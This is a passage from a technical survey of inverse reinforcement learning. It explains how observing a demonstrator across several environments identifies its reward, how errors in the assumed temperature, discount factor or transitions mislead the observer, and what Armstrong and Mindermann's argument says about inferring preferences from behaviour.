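For example, suppose the true reward is r and the observer describes possible rewards by the two numbers x and y from earlier. The observer has seen one choice in A and one in B. Another choice in either environment would double the information in some direction and at most double it in any other, so both have a score of 1. The swapped environment has a score of about 60, because the first two choices hardly distinguish r from r′. After the observer uses it twice, its score is 0.50 and A's is 0.59, so the observer goes back to A.

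This calculation used the curvature at the true reward, which a real observer doesn't know. The observer has to use the current estimate instead, and the proof requires the curvature there to be within a factor of e ≈ 2.7 of its value at the true reward. Villin and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up, in which the observer goes through the menu in turn (round-robin selection). They prove an upper bound on the number of warm-up rounds, but it is extremely conservative. The required information grows with the fourth power of the length of a demonstration, while the information from one round grows at most with its square. Their own experiments ran for 100 rounds, but with the same settings (100 steps, λ = 0.05 and one demonstration per round), the condition would take more than a hundred million rounds to meet.

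Once the warm-up is over, the largest loss in any environment on the menu is, apart from logarithmic factors, at most proportional to

d* d_U / (nm).

Here nm is the total number of demonstrations, d_U is the number of independent directions that can be identified from the menu, and d* is an effective dimension that also accounts for randomness in the transitions. The number of environments on the menu affects only the length of the warm-up.

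The proof relies on scores being unable to stay high for long. Each time the observer uses a high-scoring environment, the determinant of J (the product of the information in all the independent directions) grows by a large factor. The total information in any direction is at most proportional to the number of rounds, so this can happen only a limited number of times. The highest score on the menu must therefore fall roughly in proportion to 1/n.

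Round-robin selection has no such guarantee. If only one environment on the menu is informative, round-robin uses uninformative ones in most rounds. Its bound contains the number of environments in place of d_U. Judged by these bounds, active selection is better when there are more environments than identifiable directions. The bounds are worst cases, though, and active selection can still help on a shorter menu.

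Villin and colleagues also give an offline version for observers who can't wait for results between rounds. It chooses all the environments in advance, using the curvature for a demonstrator that acts at random. The bound still doesn't depend on the number of environments available to choose from, but its constants are much larger.

### What the menu leaves out

An observer may want to use the inferred reward in an environment that was not on the menu. For this case, Villin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most of the order of

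d* d_U / (nm) + g_⊥B²,

again ignoring logarithms. B is the largest possible size of the weight vector θ, and g_⊥ is the largest curvature of the new environment in any direction that no environment on the menu can identify. More demonstrations shrink the first term. The second is a bias that stays the same however long the observer watches and however well the observer chooses, and only a different menu can reduce it.

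For instance, if the menu contains only A, the observer can never distinguish r from r′. Confusing them does little harm in B, where the change from one to the other has a curvature of only 0.007 per choice, but more in the swapped environment, where the curvature is 0.235. The bias disappears if the menu covers every direction that matters in the new environment, even if the reward is still ambiguous in other directions. The largest principal angle between the new environment's identifiable subspace and the menu's also limits the size of the bias. This extends the earlier guarantee for a single demonstrator to a whole menu.

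### Random problems and mazes

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on randomly generated problems with 20 states, five actions and a menu of ten environments. In practice they scored environments by a determinant that accounts for all directions, not just the worst one, and the same guarantee applies to this score. One version of the method used a third of its 100 demonstrations for the warm-up, and another skipped the warm-up. They used principal angles to control how much the environments differed. Every pair of environments in a uniformly diverse menu differed by a similar, large amount, while an arbitrarily diverse menu had some environments that were close to each other and others that were isolated.

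After 100 demonstrations, they planned with each inferred reward in 1,000 environments that had not been on the menu. The largest losses, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs, were:

| Method | Uniformly diverse menu | Arbitrarily diverse menu |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' regret rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
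| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferring a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With a uniformly diverse menu, using several environments mattered far more than choosing between them. The environments were about equally useful, so active selection was close to round-robin. The choice mattered more with an arbitrarily diverse menu, where active selection reduced the loss by about a third compared with round-robin. Active selection favored environments whose rewards transferred well to most of the others, and the most isolated environment, which provided information that no other environment did. When all the environments were equivalent, every method did about equally well.

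Active selection had this advantage with only ten environments and at least 80 identifiable directions, where comparing the two bounds would have favoured round-robin. The experiment therefore supports the selection rule more than the theory's account of when the rule should help. A reward inferred from one environment also did worse than a copied policy, so planning with a badly ambiguous reward in a new environment can be worse than repeating the old behaviour.

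The second test used a menu of 100 random mazes of 49 cells each. The demonstrator could move or wait, and it earned a reward between 0 and 1 for waiting at any of three goals. Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that round-robin reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

Many of the mazes that it selected had no route to any goal. Such mazes can be informative, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had described them as giving no information and used them as an argument against random mazes. They reveal nothing about the goals, but the observer also has to learn that the other cells are worthless, because the reward has a separate unknown entry for each of the 245 pairs of cell and action. In a solvable maze, the demonstrator walks to a goal and waits there, so the observer learns little about cells off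 its path. If walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, the demonstrator wanders at random for 100 steps, which it would not do if some cell were worth more than the others. With λ = 0.05, an extra reward of 0.1 for waiting in a cell would, by itself, multiply the odds of waiting there by e², or about 7. The random wandering is therefore evidence that all the cells within reach have the same reward.

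In the jail, by contrast, the demonstrator couldn't wander. A demonstrator that can't leave a cell can only reveal preferences between its actions in that cell, and in Bajgar and colleagues' grid the observer already knew that these actions were all worth the same.

In both tests the method worked better without the warm-up, although the proof depends on it. Villin and colleagues suggest that active selection may serve the same purpose. An environment gets a very high score if it can identify a direction with almost no information so far, so the first few rounds cover the missing directions. A poor estimate of the reward probably does little harm at this stage, because the reward doesn't affect which directions an environment can identify. Round-robin eventually covers the same directions, but it takes 100 rounds to try every maze on a menu of 100.

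The evidence comes from small problems in which the observer could list every state and solve each environment exactly. The demonstrators were simulated, and the observer knew λ. Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features did not restrict it here, because every state-action pair had its own feature. In a larger problem, someone would have to supply suitable features. Villin and colleagues suggest taking them from the last hidden layer of a neural network but have not yet tried this. The method also has to solve every environment on the menu again after each round. It reuses these solutions to choose the next environment, whereas the regret rule needs many additional solutions.

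### Teaching a reward across environments

Sometimes the person who chooses the environments already knows the reward and wants a machine to learn it. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (July 2026), Larian, Lin and colleagues studied how such a teacher should choose both the environments and the kind of feedback. The teacher can demonstrate the task, compare two trajectories, correct one of the machine's trajectories, or stop the machine partway. A stop means that the machine would do better to stay where it is than to continue.

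The teacher makes no mistakes, so each piece of feedback gives linear inequalities of the form θ·(Φ⁺ − Φ⁻) ≥ 0, where Φ⁺ and Φ⁻ are the discounted feature totals of the better and the worse trajectory. A demonstration gives many inequalities, because it is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward the most with five pieces of feedback, but comparisons did with unlimited feedback, because they can also rank two bad trajectories, which demonstrations never do.

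No amount of feedback from one environment can make up for trajectories that are impossible there. If every route through a grid crosses the same amount of mud, comparing routes can't show how bad mud is. Larian and colleagues prove that whenever a second environment allows trajectories to differ in a new combination of features, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but conflicts with some from the second.

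Their algorithm starts by listing every distinct inequality that any feedback in any training environment could provide. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most inequalities not yet covered, until the chosen environments cover the whole list. Then it picks individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way. They evaluated it on two sets of 50 grids, one set with lava, and held out ten grids from each set for testing. The rewards it taught led to zero loss on the test grids in the first set and almost none in the second, for every kind of feedback. Choosing the same amount of feedback uniformly at random left a larger loss in every case.

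When teaching by demonstration, the algorithm needed an average of 4.3 grids in the first set and 5.5 in the lava set. Emergency stops required the most grids in the lava set, 12.0, because each stop compares a trajectory only with a halted version of itself. Random selection used only slightly more grids in most cases, so most of the advantage must have come from which grids and feedback the algorithm picked. When the feedback was random, stops worked better than comparisons in the lava set because they tended to happen just before the machine entered lava, while two random trajectories seldom differed in how much lava they touched.

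These results are for deterministic grids and a teacher whose feedback is always correct. The teacher must also know the reward to list the inequalities, because the direction of each one depends on which trajectory is better. An observer still inferring the reward can't write that list and has to choose environments using an estimate that may be wrong.

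## When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

An observer who combines environments assumes that the demonstrator's reward is the same in all of them. The observer also has to know the demonstrator's temperature, discount factor and beliefs about the transitions in each environment. If the observer is mistaken about any of these, two environments can still single out one reward, but it may be the wrong one.

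The two-state example shows how this happens. As before, x is the extra reward for heading for state 1, y is the reward for staying in state 1 minus the reward for staying in state 0, and moves succeed with probability p. The earlier formula for L, the advantage of heading for state 1, assumed λ = 1, but it holds at any temperature. To see why, let D = v(1) − v(0). In state 0, the soft value exceeds the value of staying by λ log(1 + e^(L/λ)). In state 1, where staying is the better action if L is positive, it exceeds the value of staying by λ log(1 + e^(−L/λ)), which is smaller by exactly L. With γ = 0.5, this gives

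D = y + 0.5D − L

L = x + 0.5pD.

The first equation gives D = 2(y − L), and substituting this into the second gives the same formula as before:

L = (x + py)/(1 + p).

The temperature λ has cancelled out. It determines only how strongly the advantage L affects behaviour, because the log-odds of heading for state 1 are L/λ.

### Four demonstrators that look alike

Suppose the true reward is r, so x = 0 and y = 1. The observer watches the demonstrator in A, where p = 1, and in B, where p = 0.5, then predicts its behaviour in a third environment, where moves succeed 20% of the time. There the true advantage is 0.2/1.2 = 1/6, so at λ = 1 the demonstrator heads for state 1 with probability 54.2%.

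In the earlier example where the temperature in B is 2 but the observer assumes 1, the observer infers the reward with x = −0.5 and y = 1.5. In the third environment, this reward gives an advantage of (−0.5 + 0.3)/1.2 = −1/6. The observer therefore predicts that the demonstrator will slightly prefer state 0, heading for state 1 45.8% of the time.

Here is how this mistake compares with two others. In every row, the demonstrator heads for state 1 62.2% of the time in A.

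| Mistake | Heads for state 1 in B | Inferred x | Inferred y | Prediction for the third environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 0 | 1 | 54.2% |
| Temperature in B is 2, but the observer assumes 1 | 54.2% | −0.5 | 1.5 | 45.8% |
| Demonstrator believes that moves in B always succeed | 62.2% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% |
| Discount factor is 0.5, but the observer assumes 0.9 | 58.3% | −1.33 | 0.70 | 49.4% |

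Each inferred reward fits the behaviour in both environments exactly, so the observer gets no warning.

The transition probabilities in the soft Bellman equations are the ones the demonstrator plans with, whether or not they are correct. In the third row, the demonstrator hasn't noticed that moves fail in B, so it behaves there as it does in A. The observer, who knows that moves fail there, concludes that the demonstrator likes the actions themselves and infers r′. An observer who knew about the false belief could put it into the equations and recover r.

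For the last row, the same derivation with a general discount factor gives

L = [ (1 − γ)x + γpy ] / (1 − γ + γp).

An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 expects the demonstrator to care a lot about where it ends up. The demonstrator heads for state 1 only 62.2% of the time, so the observer infers that it dislikes heading there.

A wrong temperature does no harm if the error is the same in both environments. If λ is 2 in A and B and the observer assumes 1, they infer half the true reward. This predicts the right behaviour wherever λ is still 2, and planning with it is as good as planning with r. Only the ratio of the two temperatures matters. If the demonstrator had been more careful in B, with λ = 2/3, the observer would have inferred r′.

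Similar environments magnify this error, just as they magnify sampling errors. If the temperature is 10% higher in B than in A, the inferred y is 1.09 instead of 1. If moves succeed 90% of the time in the second environment, the same 10% difference in temperature gives an inferred y of 1.82.

Sometimes the observer can estimate the ratio. Suppose the extra reward for heading for state 1 is 0.2 higher in state 0 than in state 1. The advantages in the two states then differ by 0.2 in every environment, so the log-odds differ by 0.2/λ. If the observer sees the log-odds differ by 0.2 in A and 0.1 in B, λ must be twice as large in B. In general, the unknown temperature adds one unknown to the linear system, and the surplus equations may determine it. They can't determine it for r, because the demonstrator's advantage is the same in both states.

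### Which errors the model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the behavioural model are harmless when the observer has a single environment and unlimited data. They call a model robust to an error if the inferred reward is still guaranteed to be equivalent to the true one. The stricter of their two standards of equivalence requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order in that environment, while the looser requires only that they have the same optimal policies.

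By the stricter standard, the maximum causal entropy model is robust only to a wrong temperature. The temperature may even depend on the reward, as when a demonstrator is more careful with more at stake. This agrees with the two-state example, where a single temperature error only rescales the reward. But the theorem covers only one environment, so it doesn't guarantee robustness when an observer combines observations from two environments with different temperatures.

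The closely related Boltzmann-rational model uses ordinary optimal values in place of soft ones. By the looser standard, it is robust to any demonstrator that has some chance of taking each action but takes the best ones most often. The causal entropy model is less robust, because it predicts that the demonstrator will favour states with many good options.

Suppose one door leads to a room with a single activity, and another leads to a room with ten activities, each worth 1 more than the single one. Ignoring discounting, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with λ = 1 chooses the second door 73% of the time. An observer who assumes the causal entropy model expects the choice between ten activities to add log 10, or about 2.3, to the second door's value. The demonstrator's behaviour shows that the second door has an advantage of only 1, so the observer concludes that each of the ten activities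 is worth about 1.3 less than the single one. The two models make identical predictions in environments A and B because the demonstrator's choices are equally random in both states.

Neither model tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the looser standard. In 2024, Skalse and Abate found that with even a small error in these, the inferred reward may not have optimal policies similar to those of the true reward. In 2022, they had presumed that it would.

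For the later result, Skalse and Abate replaced equivalence with a distance between rewards. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They proved that an observer with the wrong discount factor can't be guaranteed a distance below 0.5, however small the mistake, as long as actions have some effect on the next state. The same holds for wrong transition probabilities.

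One of their examples is a grid where the agent slips. When it tries to go right, it moves right, up and to the right, or down and to the right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. A reward that gives 1 for any of these three steps fits the same behaviour as one that gives 2 for each diagonal step and −1 for a step straight to the right, because both average 1. If the agent never actually slips, the first reward favours going right and the second penalises it.

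This example uses rewards that depend on the next state, but the problem also arises for rewards that depend only on the state and action. Suppose an observer has seen only A and believes that moves there succeed 95% of the time, when they always succeed. One reward that fits has x = 38.5 and y = −39.5. With the true transitions, it predicts that the demonstrator will head for state 1 in 37.8% of cases instead of 62.2%. The error is large because a single environment allows such extreme rewards.

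A second environment removes most of this sensitivity when the reward depends only on the state and action. If the observer makes the same mistake about A but also watches B, whose transitions they know, the only reward that fits has x = −0.03 and y = 1.06. If the rank condition holds, the solution of the linear system changes gradually with the assumed transitions and discount factors, so a small mistake in them causes a small error in the reward unless the environments are very similar.

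Skalse and Abate also studied small errors in the observed policy. Even if the observed policy is always very close to the model's prediction, the inferred reward may rank policies in the opposite order to the true reward, because a very weak preference and its reverse both lead to almost random behaviour. Excluding rewards close to zero doesn't solve this, since a large reward can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, with only a tiny part that affects behaviour.

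These are all worst-case results. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible rewards may rule out the bad cases, though the true reward must still be among those that remain. For instance, if the observer knows that only one transition has a non-zero reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal.

### Preferences and irrationality

So far, the observer has known the form of the demonstrator's mistakes and has been wrong only about the details. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what the observer can learn from behaviour without assuming anything about how rational the demonstrator is.

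They split the demonstrator into a reward and a planner. A planner is any rule that turns a reward into a policy, including all the agent's biases. If any planner is possible, any reward can explain any policy, since there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward. Three of the explanations are especially simple:

- The demonstrator wants nothing and follows the policy by rote.
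- It is rewarded for each action the policy prescribes, and greedily takes whichever action pays most at once.
- It is penalised for each of those actions, and greedily takes whichever action pays least.

More generally, if a planner and a reward explain the behaviour, so do the opposite reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily resolve this kind of ambiguity.

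In the maximum causal entropy model, multiplying the reward and the temperature λ by the same nonzero number leaves the policy unchanged, even if the number is negative. Compare a demonstrator with reward r and λ = 1 to one with reward −r and λ = −1. The second has soft values and Q-values of the opposite sign, but dividing by λ cancels the sign change, so the policy exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ) is the same. The two therefore behave identically in A, B and every other environment. The observer can reject the second explanation only by assuming that the demonstrator tends to choose what is good for it.

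Observing several environments does rule out some of the other explanations. A greedy demonstrator whose reward depends only on its state and action would behave the same way in A and B, but the true demonstrator doesn't. Keeping this explanation would require a reward that also depends on the environment. The observations can't rule out the demonstrator that wants nothing, because its planner can prescribe a different policy for each environment.

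When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three explanations above. Any planner and reward that explain the behaviour also generate the policy, so none can be much simpler than these three. Similarly, an explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. These results hold for any programming language that can express the necessary operations briefly.

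Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would find reasonable is considerably more complex. Their reasons are mostly qualitative. For example, a reasonable explanation has to specify how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price people will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on the price they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and the same person's judgement changes over time.

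This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A reasonable explanation may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, because the behaviour is complex too. The argument may also prove too much. One could explain the history of the universe by laws of physics that list every event, at most slightly longer than the shortest program that generates those events. Yet few people conclude that a preference for simplicity is useless in physics.

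But this objection doesn't help the observer choose between a reward and its opposite, which are about equally simple whether or not the conjecture is true. It also doesn't settle which parts of a person's psychology count as wants and which as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, about what counts as rational or what people are likely to want, which behaviour alone can't supply. They think people must already share such assumptions, since people often agree about each other's motives.

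How much this matters depends on the observer's goal. Someone who only wants to predict the two-state demonstrator can use either r with λ = 1 or −r with λ = −1, since both give identical predictions everywhere. A machine built to help the demonstrator needs the right reward, because under −r it would take the demonstrator to state 0.

### Bounds for a nearly optimal demonstrator

Other results are more encouraging. Villin and colleagues report that their guarantees for transfer to new environments still hold when the observer assumes the wrong temperature, with an additional error proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also allows for demonstrators that don't follow the model exactly, with an extra error term for their suboptimality.

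In the two-state example, a demonstrator whose temperature in B is 2 instead of 1 loses only about 0.007, measured by its true reward plus the entropy bonus at the assumed temperature.

The observer's mistake causes a larger loss than the demonstrator's. In the environment where 20% of moves succeed, a policy based on the inferred reward loses about 0.028 compared with the best policy at λ = 1, four times the demonstrator's loss. In the version of A where "stay" and "move" swap their effects, the inferred reward predicts an 82% chance that the demonstrator will head for state 1, instead of 62%. The loss there is about 0.18, 26 times the demonstrator's. A reward that predicts the wrong preference can therefore cause a small loss in one environment and a much larger one in another.

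These bounds are consistent with Skalse and Abate's results, which concern a single environment and allow extreme rewards. They leave Armstrong and Mindermann's problem unsolved, because a bound proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality is useful only if the demonstrator is nearly optimal for its true reward, and we can't tell whether it is from its behaviour alone. If the true reward were −r and the demonstrator had λ = −1, its suboptimality would be large and the bound would guarantee very little.

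### Rewards that differ between environments

The assumption that the reward stays the same can also fail. Suppose the demonstrator likes being in state 1 only half as much in B as in A. Halving the reward has the same effect on behaviour as doubling the temperature, so the observer again infers x = −0.5 and y = 1.5.

Before the theorems about combining environments, Gleave and Habryka (2018) studied tasks with related but different rewards in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They considered a robot that learns to grasp several kinds of container, where demonstrations of one task should help with the others. Their method fits separate weights θ_i to each task and adds a penalty proportional to ‖θ_i − θ̄‖², where θ̄ is the average over the tasks. The penalty keeps a task's weights close to the average when it has few demonstrations, but many demonstrations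 can move them further away.

The test used a 9 × 9 grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One demonstrator liked silver and was neutral about gold, another liked gold and was neutral about silver, and a third liked both. The method received 1,000 demonstrations from each of two demonstrators and between 1 and 100 from the remaining one. It wasn't given the contents of each cell, so it had to learn a reward for every cell.

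After two demonstrations from the remaining demonstrator, the inferred reward led to a nearly optimal policy in all five runs. A method that used only that demonstrator's data needed at least 50 demonstrations, even in its best run. Pooling all the data as if everyone had the same reward worked for the demonstrator that liked both metals, since a policy that seeks out either one is nearly optimal for it. For each of the other two, the pooled reward never led to a positive total in any run.

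When there were few demonstrations, the results depended on chance if the penalty was weak or very strong. A very strong penalty probably had this effect because it made each reward too sensitive to the other demonstrators' data.

In these tests the rewards changed and the transition probabilities stayed the same, so the other tasks couldn't remove the ambiguity due to potential shaping. The penalty wouldn't have helped with A and B either. The behaviour in each environment is consistent with every reward on a line, and the two lines cross at x = −0.5 and y = 1.5. Choosing that reward for both environments fits the data perfectly and makes the penalty zero, so the method would show no change in the reward.

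Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, consider people who perform the same task but have different personal preferences. If the observer pools their demonstrations, the inferred reward may reflect habits unrelated to the task. The paper's method keeps each person's data separate and penalises rewards whose relationship to good performance varies from person to person. Policies trained on the resulting rewards did better when the researchers changed the transition probabilities. The method needs a common task reward, so it wouldn't explain a person whose goal changes with the environment.

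### Evidence about people

There is little evidence that people meet the assumptions needed to combine environments. Cao et al., Rolland et al. and Villin et al. all tested their methods on simulated demonstrators. The data from Pittsburgh taxi drivers come closer to a real test, but the drivers used the same road network throughout, and the researchers did not check whether the drivers' temperature or beliefs varied from trip to trip.

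Skalse cites extensive research suggesting that people discount the future hyperbolically instead of by a constant factor. In a simple version of hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + t). Delaying an immediate reward by one step halves its weight, but delaying a reward from the third step to the fourth reduces its weight by only a fifth. An observer who fits a constant discount factor would therefore find the same person impatient in an environment with short delays and patient in one with long delays. Estimates of human discount rates also vary widely, as Skalse and Abate note, so the observer can't look up the right value.

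People are often sensitive to risk too, but the standard model accounts only for average rewards. In B, heading for state 1 is a gamble from state 0 but a safe choice from state 1. A cautious person would leave state 0 less often than the model predicts, but would be no less likely to stay in state 1. The surplus equation could detect this difference between the states, although it could not detect a change in temperature.

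Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the noisy model explains human behaviour better on various data sets, but they also cite work showing that it fails when people repeat the same mistake. If someone keeps choosing a worse option out of habit or impatience, the repetition counts under the model as evidence that they prefer it.

One response is to build known biases into the model. Skalse describes an empirical study in which Chan and colleagues used many models from behavioural psychology. They found that a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrank as the model improved. Another response is to learn the model of behaviour from data. Shah and colleagues tried learning it separately from the reward but ran into serious practical difficulties.

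Researchers could test the assumptions directly by inferring a person's reward from two environments and using it to predict their choices in a third. If a person in the two-state example became twice as random in B, the inferred reward would predict that they head for state 1 in 45.8% of their choices in the third environment, while the true figure at λ = 1 would be 54.2%. With about 150 choices there, the gap between the two figures would be two standard errors.
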